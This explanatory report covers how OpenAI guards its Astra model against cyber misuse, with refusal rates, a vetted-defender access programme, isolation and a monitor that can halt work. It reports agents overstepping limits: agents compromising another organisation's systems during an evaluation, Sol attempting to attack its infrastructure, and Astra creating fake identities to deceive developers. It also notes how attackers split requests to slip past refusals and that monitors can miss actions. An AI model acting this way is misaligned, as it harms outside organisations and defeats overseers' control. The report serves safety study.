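| | Misuse by people | Unauthorised actions by the model |
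|---|---|---|
| When it can happen | Mainly once people have access | During development and after release |
| Main defence | Refusals, filters and limits on access | Training the model to respect restrictions |
| Further defences | Account reviews and bans | Isolation, and monitoring that can stop the model's work |

OpenAI considers three catastrophic misuse scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asks whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort an attacker needs. It looks at entire campaigns because a user can split an attack into steps that each seem harmless and spread them over several accounts.

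No single safeguard fully blocks this pathway. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can keep trying until a request gets through, so OpenAI adds filters and can ban accounts that make repeated attempts.

OpenAI also gives vetted defenders wider access through a programme called Daybreak. With the usual safeguards, Astra completes 2.4% of test requests for exploits that demonstrate a flaw, and with Daybreak Blue access it completes 92%. The model therefore still has the capability, and an attacker who took over a defender's account could use it. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they get this access.

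Vetting users does not prevent a model from acting on its own. OpenAI had seen this in the Hugging Face incident, when agents that were supposed to be completing a cyber evaluation compromised another organisation's systems. It then paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It later built a test that gives a model the chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted the attack in 56% of runs and that Astra never did.

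The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports contrary evidence. In fully simulated cyber evaluations, with its cyber filters off, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5 did. For example, it created fake identities and used them to deceive software developers. Both results can be true because the tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of target without learning to stay within its task in general.

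The result affects the choice of safeguards because OpenAI relies mainly on the model's training to close this pathway. If the training doesn't carry over to new situations, isolation and monitoring matter more. Isolation can protect outsiders while a model is in a laboratory, but customers often need Astra to work on systems connected to the internet. For them, OpenAI runs a monitor alongside the model that can pause or end its work. The company warns that the monitor may miss some harmful actions and that others may happen before it intervenes.
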